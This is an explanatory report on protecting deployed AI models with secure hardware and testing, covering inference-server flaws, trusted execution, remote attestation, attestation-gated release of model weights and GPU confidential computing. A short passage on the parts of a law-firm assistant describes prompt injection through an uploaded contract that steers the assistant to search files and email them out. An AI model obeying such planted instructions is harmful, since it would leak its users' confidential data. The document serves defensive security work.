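# Secure hardware and testing tools for AI systems

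## AI components and the places where they can be attacked

An AI system in use has many parts besides the model. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. It needs a server program to load it, a graphics processor (GPU) to do the arithmetic, and other software to carry questions in and answers out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also counts prompts, document retrieval, stored memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of such a system. An attacker who wants to steal the model, read its users' messages or falsify its answers can start at any of these parts.

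Secure hardware and testing tools, both borrowed from ordinary computer security, can help defend AI systems. Secure hardware isolates a running program from the rest of the machine and provides signed evidence of which program is running. Testing tools look for flaws in the model and the software around it, ideally before an attacker finds them. Which defence helps depends on what the attacker wants and which parts of the system they can reach. Security engineers use three terms to describe these.

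### Attack surface, threat model and trusted computing base

The US standards agency NIST defines an *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Every new feature that accepts input or returns output enlarges this surface.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can and cannot do. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), for example, the attacker wants the model's weights and has already broken into the server that holds them, but has no physical access to the building. This attacker cannot carry the weights out on a USB drive and has to send them over the network, so a defender using this threat model monitors the network.

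Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, traditionally worried about hostile programs running on top of the kernel and about a few outside channels, such as the network and USB ports. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that the threats are different when the kernel runs inside a hardware-protected virtual machine. The machine underneath may then be hostile too, and channels that developers previously had no reason to guard become part of the attack surface.

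The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* describes it as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces a security policy. These components are called "trusted" because the claim depends on them, and designers try to keep the base small because a failure in any one of them breaks the claim. Cohere's *Security Model*, a page about the encrypted version of the AI company's model service, lists the full base: the CPU and GPU with their firmware, an Intel service that checks the hardware's reports, the pipeline that builds the software, the software images that run inside the protected area, and the customer's own computer. Cohere itself, the cloud provider and the network are outside it. Cohere calls this set deliberately small, but it still spans several companies. Some of the firmware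 is also closed source, so customers can confirm its version but cannot inspect it.

### The parts of one assistant

A software company might sell law firms an AI assistant. The company trains its own version of a language model and runs it on a machine rented from a cloud provider. Lawyers type questions or upload contracts, and the assistant can search a firm's files and send email. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties in such an arrangement: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. In its threat model, each party treats the other two as possible attackers.

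The lawyers' input is the most exposed part. An attacker who chooses input carefully can change what the model outputs, extract the hidden instructions the company placed before the conversation, or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which maps where attacks enter a model service, places this kind of copying at the user level. An attacker can also compromise the model earlier by slipping material into its training data, which can alter its later answers without the attacker touching the machine.

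A model is stored on disk as a file, and a thief who copies the file has the whole model. The file can also carry code. The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server (the software that loads a model, receives requests and returns outputs). Model files often come with a chat template, a short text that specifies how the server should format a conversation. SGLang processed the template without a sandbox, so malicious Python code inside it ran on the server when a request reached a particular address. Two other programs for running models, llama_cpp_python and vLLM, had earlier flaws of the same class.

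*CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, describes a separate vLLM flaw. vLLM relied on an "assert" statement for a security check while loading part of a model, but Python skips such statements when it runs in optimised mode. In that mode, anyone who published a malicious model on the sharing site Hugging Face could run code on a server that loaded it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.22.0.

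An attacker who controls the inference server can access the model's weights, prompts and answers, which all pass through it. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a way to attack Triton, Nvidia's inference server. Wiz's researchers sent Triton an oversized request and received an error message that contained the name of a private memory region. Triton lets clients register shared memory by name to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check whether a name referred to the client's own region. An outsider with the leaked name could therefore read and write the server's internal memory. Wiz concluded that the attacker could then take over the server, steal models, intercept data and change answers. Nvidia released a patch in August 2025.

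Some servers are easier to attack. On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang, none of which had a patch at the time. If the operator had not set an access key, a remote attacker could use two of the server's own functions to broadcast the weights and collect the entire model. Another flaw let a user submit an image link that made the server read its own local files. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) attributes the wider problem to young, fast-changing software that organisations run outside hardened environments, and adds that intruders also gain free use of expensive GPUs.

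The server and the components around it depend on libraries of ready-made code, and an attacker who compromises a library gains the same access as the program that uses it. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a package that routes requests to many model providers. The releases contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor, according to a notice posted on Openwall (2026). The attacker got in with an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. Testing tools with access to secrets add to the attack surface, as any other program with that access would.

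The libraries depend on the GPU's driver, which passes work from the operating system to the chip, and on the firmware on the card. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that flaws in either could let an attacker read protected memory, switch on debugging features or load an additional program that spies on the model. The main target is GPU memory, which holds the weights, prompts and answers unencrypted during the computation because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed these models need. An attacker who reads GPU memory gets the model and the lawyers' questions, and altering it can change the answers.

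The host is the physical machine and the software that controls it, including the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. Anyone who controls an ordinary host can access everything in its memory. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) distinguishes two harms that can result. A dishonest provider can violate privacy by reading the data, or violate what the paper calls veracity by running a different program from the one the customer requested and sending back false results. For example, the law firm might pay for one model and receive answers from a cheaper one.

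Tools extend the attack surface beyond the machine. An attacker who steers the assistant, perhaps through instructions hidden in an uploaded contract (prompt injection), can do whatever the tools allow, which here means searching a firm's files and emailing them out. Writing about its own agent products, Anthropic reports that it has put most of its effort into containment, using sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing traffic to restrict what an agent can do, whatever it attempts. Many of the company's most surprising security failures also occurred in containment.

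### Four attackers

A remote user reaches the assistant over a network. This may be a paying customer, or anyone if the server has no access control. People who publish a poisoned model file or library belong in the same group, because they also act from a distance and wait for a victim to download it.

An attacker may also be another customer on the same machine. Cloud providers often use containers to divide a GPU machine among customers. Containers separate programs but share one operating system kernel. In July 2025 Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. The flaw could let a malicious customer break out of a container and then steal or manipulate the data and models of every other customer on that hardware. Wiz had demonstrated similar escapes at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean a few months earlier.

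The operator of the host does not need to exploit a flaw, because they already control its operating system and hypervisor. The operator may be a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this kind of hardware, refers to the "owner/operator/pwner" of a platform, where "pwner" is slang for such an intruder. The Consortium states that it aims to make the operator's route to the data "not economically or logically viable", but concedes that a nation state may weigh the costs differently. An operator can also switch the machine off, which current secure hardware does not defend against.

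Someone with physical access can open the case. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis says secure hardware should handle basic physical attacks, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, listening on the wires between components or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes long, invasive work such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. The Consortium's later *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), however, says the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's physical security. Because the operator usually employs the security staff, this also weakens the claim that secure hardware protects against the operator.

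### The 2018 proposals

The pairing of secure hardware and testing tools as a research programme for AI goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018). The report drew on a workshop held at Oxford in 2017 and is mostly about criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. Its Appendix B, a list of questions for further research, has entries called "Security Tools" and "Secure Hardware".

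The entry on tools argues from analogy. Software developers already had programs for testing, fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs to find crashes) and detecting anomalies, and the report asked whether AI developers could have the same. It suggested four kinds:

- automatic generation of adversarial data, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail
- tools for analysing a model's classification errors
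- automatic detection of attempts to extract a model, or scan it for vulnerabilities, from a distance
- automatic suggestions for making a model more robust

Detecting model extraction has since become a practical engineering task. *Inference-Layer Security* proposes a detector, built from decision trees, that looks for abuse in records of account behavior. The rationale is that an attacker's cluster of linked accounts has the same shape whichever model it targets.

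The hardware entry notes that AI was moving onto specialised chips, which could make it easier to spread secure hardware for AI than to persuade everyone to adopt secure general-purpose processors. It proposes a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original. This was meant to control how many copies of a dangerous system exist, a broader aim than protecting a company's property. The entry also proposes hardware-level access restrictions and audits, and tamper-proof chips. Tamper resistance would keep outsiders from working out a system's internals from its physical emissions and would make stolen hardware useless for duplicating a model. It would also let an organisation commit credibly to safe operation, by fixing certain software properties in a chip that would break down if someone interfered with it.

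Brundage and colleagues noted that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones and that, to their knowledge, nobody had developed any specifically for AI. They also warned that manufacturers could undermine the security of their own products. The concern about manufacturers still applies. According to *Double Blind Evals*, a cloud provider could break the guarantee of today's secure hardware only by colluding with the chip's maker. This gives considerable protection to a customer who thinks such collusion unlikely, provided the hardware has no exploitable flaws, but the maker remains in the trusted computing base.

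Much of the programme predates the 2018 report. The report credits the suggestion of secure enclaves for AI, protected areas that even a compromised operating system cannot read, to *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), by Stoica and colleagues, which had appeared two months earlier. That paper noted that enclaves existed only on a few general-purpose processors and proposed research on extending them to GPUs and Google's AI chips. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Nvidia's GPUs now support them from the Hopper generation onward. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) took up another part of the idea, hardware that lets an organisation show others how it uses its computing power.

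### Isolation and testing

Isolation limits who can reach a component, while testing finds flaws in whatever people can still reach. The law firms' assistant needs both because some attackers may administer the host machine and others may connect remotely. Suppose the company moves its inference server into a protected virtual machine. The cloud provider's administrators can no longer read the prompts in memory. Testing could not have stopped them, because they didn't need a bug to read memory. But lawyers still have to send questions to the server, so a remote user can still reach it. If the server is an SGLang installation with the weight-broadcasting flaw and an open network interface, it will still send out the weights from inside the protected machine.

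The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that confidential computing addresses threats from outside the workload and does not protect against vulnerabilities in the operating system, utilities or application within the protected boundary. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also says that it cannot secure an entire system on its own, and advises users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development.

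## How trusted execution and remote attestation work

A cloud customer can encrypt files on disk and traffic on the network, so a thief who copies either gets only ciphertext. But the server must decrypt the model's weights and a user's question before it can use them, which leaves both readable in memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes this as the gap left by encryption at rest and in transit.

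A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. The processor computes on the decrypted values in its registers and caches, then encrypts the result before sending it out. Hardware checks stop other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, from reading the decrypted values. Because the computation still runs on unencrypted data, the security of a TEE depends on the chip. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

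### From enclaves to confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect part of a single program. *Intel TDX overview*, a post on the Anoma forum, explains that a developer writes a program and loads it into an enclave, where the hardware keeps outsiders from reading or changing it. The trusted computing base is small, with only the processor and its firmware, a few helper programs from Intel, and the code in the enclave. The main inconvenience is that the operating system is excluded, so enclave code cannot call it directly, and developers have to split their programs in two or add a compatibility layer.

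Early enclaves were also far too small for language models. They had at most 256 megabytes of encrypted memory, according to an article quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes.

Confidential virtual machines protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software runs with few changes. AMD's first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), came out in 2017 and encrypted only memory. The second version also protected the processor's registers, and the current one, SEV-SNP, also stops the hypervisor from tampering with the virtual machine's memory. Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which calls its protected machines realms.

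CCA reached data centres later than the other two. In October 2025, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Proof of Cloud* that they knew of no widely sold hardware that supported it. A month later, Bilgin and Stemen (2025) reported in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that Microsoft had put its first production servers with a CCA-capable processor into service. Microsoft (2026) has since opened an early preview of virtual machines on that chip.

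The chip holds the key that encrypts memory. In TDX, according to Rezabek and colleagues, the hardware derives a separate key for each virtual machine from secrets inside the processor. On AMD's chips, a small security processor manages the keys. Neither the cloud provider nor the customer sees them.

The host keeps most of its other powers. The hypervisor decides when the virtual machine runs and on which processor core, and can interrupt it at any time. It also supplies the physical memory and carries all disk and network traffic, so it can deny the virtual machine resources, drop its messages or delete it. It can also observe when the virtual machine uses memory or sends data, which opens side channels. The software inside has to encrypt its own files and connections and treat anything from the host as possibly hostile.

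The trusted computing base also grows to include a full operating system, its drivers and libraries, and the inference server. Some clouds add a paravisor, a layer inside the virtual machine that supplies virtual drivers and lets the provider move the machine between hosts. Rezabek and colleagues point out that customers need the paravisor's source code to build it themselves and confirm that the result matches what is running. Azure customers lacked that source code until Microsoft adopted an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL.

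### Memory encryption

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Each block's ciphertext depends on the key, the data and the block's address in memory, so the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. The encryption mode is deterministic, meaning it uses no random number or counter, so under one key the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

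Anyone who can see the encrypted memory can then tell, without the key, whether a block has changed and whether it has gone back to an earlier value. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer can sort the writes into two groups, and can read them all once they know the value of any one write.

The first SGX chips mixed a counter into each encryption and increased it at every write, so writing the same value again produced new ciphertext. They also stored an authentication code, a short keyed checksum, for the data, and arranged the counters in a tree whose top stayed on the chip. The checksum failed if an attacker altered the ciphertext, and the counter no longer matched if the attacker restored an old block together with its old checksum.

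This protection adds more overhead as memory grows. The counters and checksums take up space, and a single read can require several more reads to check the tree, which gets taller as memory is added. According to the article quoted under Schneier's post, server chips often have to encrypt terabytes, and randomised encryption does not scale that far without serious performance penalties. Chip designers chose the deterministic mode and dropped the tree, including in later server versions of SGX.

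SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages it doesn't own. TDX has similar access rules and can also store an authentication code with the data. These access rules stop hostile software, but they have no effect on an interposer, a small device wired between the processor and its memory.

Replay is the hardest attack to defend against. Suppose the law firms' assistant records in memory whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker with an interposer copies the encrypted block while an administrator is logged in and writes it back during the attacker's own session. The old block decrypts correctly because the key and the address are the same. An authentication code does not prevent this, because the attacker can restore the old code too.

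Software can hide repeated values by making each block of data unique before encryption. The researchers quoted in the same article suggest placing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, which doubles the memory the data needs.

### Measuring the software

Memory encryption is of little use if the host can start a different program in the protected machine, so the customer also needs evidence of what was loaded. This evidence accumulates from the moment the machine starts.

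Secure boot, the older safeguard, has each stage of startup check a digital signature on the next stage and refuse to run anything unsigned. This keeps out unknown software, but it leaves no record for a remote customer, and a signed older version with a known flaw may still pass.

Measured boot makes the record. Before a stage hands over control, it computes a hash of the next component: a short, fixed-length value that changes completely if any bit of the component changes. It then folds the hash into a register with the formula

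M_new = H(M_old || H(component))

where H is the hash function, M is the register's content and || means joining two values end to end. A simplified machine with one register might load firmware, then a kernel, then an inference server:

- M1 = H(0 || H(firmware))
- M2 = H(M1 || H(kernel))
- M3 = H(M2 || H(server))

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value or undo an earlier step. A malicious kernel could record a false measurement of the server it loads, but the firmware has already measured the kernel, so M2 would reveal the malicious kernel. The chain has to begin with an unmeasured component, called the root of trust, which is usually code or circuitry fixed by the manufacturer.

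Real designs use several registers. Rezabek and colleagues map them as follows:

| Component | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial virtual firmware | MRTD | LAUNCH_DIGEST | RIM |
| Firmware data and settings | RTMR[0] | none | REM[0] |
| Kernel and boot parameters | RTMR[1] | none | REM[1] |
| Operating system applications | RTMR[2] | none | REM[2] |

AMD's hardware records only the state at launch. To cover later stages, an operator has to include them in the launch image or run a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM) inside the protected machine. A TPM is a security component that stores and signs measurements, and a virtual TPM does this in software.

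### The signed report

Remote attestation lets a remote party, called the verifier, check the measurements in the registers. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine puts the nonce in a free field of the report, which is 64 bytes long in TDX, and the platform signs the nonce and the measurements together. Without the nonce, a dishonest host could record a good report, change the software and keep presenting the old report.

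The signature is useful only if the verifier can connect it to a real chip. In TDX, as Rezabek and colleagues describe it, this takes several links:

1. An Intel enclave on the machine, the quoting enclave, creates the key pair that will sign reports.
2. A second Intel enclave checks the first and signs a statement that contains a hash of the new public key. It signs with a key derived from secrets in that processor and from the version of its security firmware.
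3. Intel's provisioning service issues a certificate for the second enclave's key, which ties it to that machine.

The verifier checks the chain of signatures from Intel's published root certificate down to the report. Arm's CCA splits the evidence into two parts, according to the slides *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*. A platform key signs a statement about the machine's boot state and the public half of a realm key. The realm key then signs the measurements of the virtual machine.

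A correct signature shows only that the measurements are genuine. The verifier still has to compare them with reference values, which are the hashes of software it has decided to accept. These usually come from a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The verifier also checks that the firmware is recent enough, that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate, and that the virtual machine has the expected settings, since a debugging mode, for example, could let the host read the machine's memory.

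### Releasing the key to an encrypted model

Attestation can control who gets a decryption key. Bartock and colleagues build their NIST prototype around this idea, with an encrypted model that analyses sample health data. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar system for a model owner whose customers run the model on their own machines. The company behind the law firms' assistant could use the method like this:

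1. The company encrypts the weights and uploads the file to the cloud provider's storage. It gives the key to a key broker, a program that runs in a TEE of its own, together with a policy listing the measurements it accepts.
2. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine from the company's software image, and the startup chain measures each component.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of public and private keys and requests a nonce from the broker.
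4. It puts a hash of the nonce and the new public key in the report's free field, and the platform signs the report.
5. The broker checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server loads them.

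Including the public key in the report in step 4 prevents a relay attack. If the report held only the nonce, a dishonest host could obtain a valid report from an honest virtual machine, present it as its own and give the broker a different public key. The broker would then send the model key to the dishonest host. If the model runs on a GPU, the broker also needs a report from the GPU.

Now suppose an administrator at the cloud provider edits the inference server so that it copies every prompt to a log, then restarts the machine. The firmware and kernel are the same, so M1 and M2 are unchanged. The hash of the server is different, so the register ends at a value other than M3. The chip signs this value, the broker finds no match in its policy, and it sends no key. The machine runs, but the administrator's file stays encrypted. To get the key, the administrator would have to find an extra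 component that brings the register back to exactly M3, and no practical method of doing so is known for a sound hash function.

The check can accept vulnerable software if the policy is out of date. vLLM releases before 0.22.0 have the malicious-model flaw described earlier, but their measurements are still valid. If the company leaves one of those releases on the list, the host can start it and receive the key.

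Unmeasured files are another weakness. Confidential AI notes that a report usually covers only what is present at launch. If the server fetches a chat template after startup, an attacker can replace the template without changing any register. The company found a broader form of the problem in its own product, which runs many containers inside one protected machine. All the containers had the same report, so any of them could have fetched another's secrets. Confidential AI responded by giving each workload a separate identity and binding it into the report. A container with a different image, or with the same image and different start-up arguments, now gets no key.

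In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this kind of exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is meant for AI developers whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer signs a set of conditions, and the broker releases the key only to a machine that meets them. The developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas earlier products protected the customer from the model.

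OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. But the public version's demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with invented evidence, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works as written, so a developer still has to test the actual machines.

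### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the chip's type and firmware version, and the software that the startup chain measured. It does not include an assessment of that software's quality. An inference server with an exploitable flaw still has a stable hash, and the broker will release the weights to it.

The attestation report also does not show who has had access to the signing key. Pogorelec points out that a signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the key. Researchers have extracted such keys through physical attacks, including TEE.fail in 2025.

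An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. Location matters because Intel and AMD exclude active tampering, such as the use of an interposer, from the attacks their designs are meant to resist, and Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. A customer may reasonably expect a large cloud provider to guard its buildings, but a server in the operator's garage could produce the same valid report.

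Rezabek and colleagues propose that the data centre add a second signature. Their method uses a TPM that is certified by the cloud provider and records the startup with the same kind of hash chain. The verifier requests evidence from both the TDX hardware and the TPM, and checks that the two sets of registers agree. If they do, the protected machine and the provider's TPM belong to the same physical server. The researchers built this on Google Cloud with TDX and proved its security in a formal model. The method does not yet work on SEV-SNP, which lacks the later registers.

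The argument for this method is partly economic. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from attacking its own servers than it could gain. This is plausible for a large provider and an ordinary customer, but less so if a government can compel the provider or if a single model is worth billions. If the second signature fails, the original report still protects the customer.

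### Trust in the manufacturer

Intel certifies the keys of TDX machines, writes the enclaves that sign the reports and decides which firmware versions count as secure. AMD has a similar role for SEV-SNP. If a manufacturer certified a key that existed outside any chip, whoever held it could sign reports for a machine that doesn't exist, and these would pass every check in the example above. An intruder who stole the manufacturer's root key could do the same, and customers would have no independent way to detect either.

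The CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes dependence on the processor vendor as a problem for enterprises that need independence or must satisfy regulators, and asks whether they could partly separate the root of trust from that vendor. The data centre's signature helps a little, because a forger would also need matching evidence from the provider's TPM. But the processor would still be Intel's, and checking signatures cannot detect a deliberate weakness in a circuit.

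A dishonest cloud provider would still need the manufacturer's help, but this protects customers only if they check the attestation reports themselves instead of trusting the provider's word that the reports are valid. All the major cloud providers keep control of some of the trusted software, and some intervene in the attestation process.

### Replacing the signatures

Quantum computers could eventually forge the signatures on attestation reports. In the talk *Q-Day survival guide*, Red Hat security engineer Savage (2026) notes that TDX and SEV-SNP sign with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. Savage cites a March 2026 estimate that 26,000 quantum bits might break a common elliptic-curve standard within days. The largest array at the time had 6,100 quantum bits and could not yet perform all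 the necessary operations.

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for the security of classified systems, advised their owners to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the methods. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agencies in Britain and Australia and eight technology companies also called for faster migration. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes US officials saying the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

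The warnings apply to confidential computing because an attestation chain starts from a hardware root of trust. The NSA singles out these roots and firmware signatures, which it says may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs, quoted in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), stressed that nobody had broken RSA, another widely used public-key method, but said that owners would have to replace devices whose cryptography was set at the factory.

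Someone who could forge ECDSA signatures could fabricate a report with the right measurements and receive the model key for the law firms' assistant on an unprotected machine. Forgery could not compromise earlier exchanges, because the broker decides on each report immediately and then discards the nonce. However, Savage warns that defenders will not know when forgery has become possible.

Key delivery is already exposed, because an eavesdropper can record the broker's encrypted message today, copy the encrypted weights, and open both once quantum computers can break the public-key encryption. Savage lists Trustee, an open-source key broker, among the projects that still use vulnerable methods to transport keys. Developers can fix key delivery in software. The AES encryption of memory is much safer because quantum computers offer no comparable shortcut for breaking it. TDX and SEV-SNP use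 a shorter AES key than the NSA's newest rules allow, but Savage describes this as a compliance failure, not a vulnerability.

The replacement signatures also have drawbacks. *ML-DSA*, the main US standard, is compact and quick to check, but *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) warns that it needs careful protection against side channels, a particular concern when the signing key is on a machine an attacker controls. ML-DSA also relies on mathematical problems involving lattices, on which Anthropic published new results in the same week as the NSA's warning. Otto reports that the results offer no practical attack, though they left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run.

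Signatures built only from hash functions do not rely on lattices. Some require the signer to track which one-time keys it has used, which suits a manufacturer signing occasional firmware updates better than a server signing reports all day. SLH-DSA, the standard without this requirement, produces large signatures. The NSA therefore also asks buyers to choose systems with enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again.

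The official deadlines are close compared with the life of a server. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. According to Savage, other important federal systems must have new signatures by the end of 2031. The US defence department will phase out any system that cannot support the new methods by the end of 2030. These rules don't bind a private company renting machines for law firms, but the machines would use the same makes of chip.

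Savage concluded in June 2026 that owners would have to replace, within two to four years, any current confidential computing hardware that software or firmware updates could not fix. At that time, AMD, Intel and Nvidia had not published timetables for post-quantum roots of trust, though an Intel speaker had just promised that all the company's products would be fully post-quantum by 2029.

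## Confidential computing on GPUs and what it costs

A confidential virtual machine protects data only while it is in the CPU or in the machine's encrypted memory. A disk outside that boundary can store ciphertext without the key, but a GPU has to hold the weights and prompts in plaintext in its own memory while it computes on them.

The route to that memory is exposed too, because data travels between the CPU and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, and whoever controls the host can read or alter the traffic. With only a CPU TEE, the law firms' assistant would decrypt its weights in an attested virtual machine and then send them in plaintext to a card that the host can inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed neural networks from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses.

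GPU confidential computing extends the TEE to the GPU and its link with the CPU. Academic designs came first. Graviton (2018), for example, changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could only emulate the change because Nvidia's hardware is proprietary. Nvidia built the first commercial version into its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. It requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, such as one protected by TDX or SEV-SNP.

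### How the H100 protects a workload

Nvidia has published overviews of its design for confidential computing on GPUs but few details. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the design from patents, driver source code and intercepted messages. They presented the work at the MLSys conference in 2026.

The design is meant to protect against an attacker who controls the host, watches the PCIe link, and can load altered firmware onto the card or unplug the card and attach it elsewhere. It doesn't cover an attacker who switches the machine off or opens the chip package to probe the memory inside. The second exclusion matters because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. A firewall controls access to it instead (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*).

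Protection starts with signed firmware. The GPU contains several small processors, and the first to start is the Foundation Security Processor, whose initial code is fixed in the chip. The Nvidia driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, passes it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the card. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on this firmware before letting it run. An attacker can still write altered firmware to the card, but it will fail this check. A third processor, SEC2, starts later and handles much of the security work.

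The driver and the GPU System Processor then use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. Six protect messages to and from the GPU System Processor, six protect messages to SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy-engine channel keeps a counter that increases with every message. If the host sends an old message again, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it. The CPU's memory encryption lacks this protection against replay.

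Next, the GPU restricts the host's access to its registers and memory. Normally, an administrator can read and change the card's control registers through an address window called BAR0, and can reach GPU memory through similar windows. In confidential mode, a circuit called the BAR0 Decoupler hides most of the registers, and the firewall blocks the host from a large area of GPU memory called the compute protected region.

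The weights, prompts and answers stay in this region during the computation. Once a GPU compute engine has accessed the region, the hardware blocks that engine from accessing any memory outside it, so a malicious program on the GPU cannot simply copy plaintext to an unprotected area. Data leaves the region only through the copy engines, which encrypt it.

The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly into the protected region. They exchange data through staging buffers, also called bounce buffers, in ordinary memory that the host can read. A prompt takes this route:

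1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt with a session key and adds an authentication code.
2. It copies the result into a staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the code and decrypts the prompt inside the protected region.

The answer returns the same way in reverse.

Before sending secret data to the GPU, the virtual machine needs evidence that the GPU is genuine. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the driver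 supplies a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If all the checks pass, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The trusted computing base now includes Nvidia as well as the CPU maker. A key broker also has to guard against a host that presents an attestation report from a GPU elsewhere as its own.

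These checks are quick. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a TDX virtual machine and an H200, a later Hopper GPU, took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. The verifier was on the same host and skipped some checks because the server was a pre-production model, so a real deployment would probably take longer. But attestation happens at startup, not at every question, so even several seconds would hardly matter.

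Schambach and colleagues also describe an insider whom neither report excludes. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, which lets an administrator open a command line inside a running container. In a confidential virtual machine, that command line is inside the protected boundary, so the administrator can read the data there while every measurement remains correct. Their system, EnclaveX, measures each application separately and gives the decryption keys only to the application. It also disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's operating system. The extra attestation took about 15 milliseconds, and EnclaveX did not measurably slow the model more than confidential mode already does.

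### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues also tested how completely the H100 hides a workload. They attached one GPU to a virtual machine on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, and substituted their own versions of libraries that the closed parts call. They could then compare what the driver sent with what a hostile host would find in shared memory.

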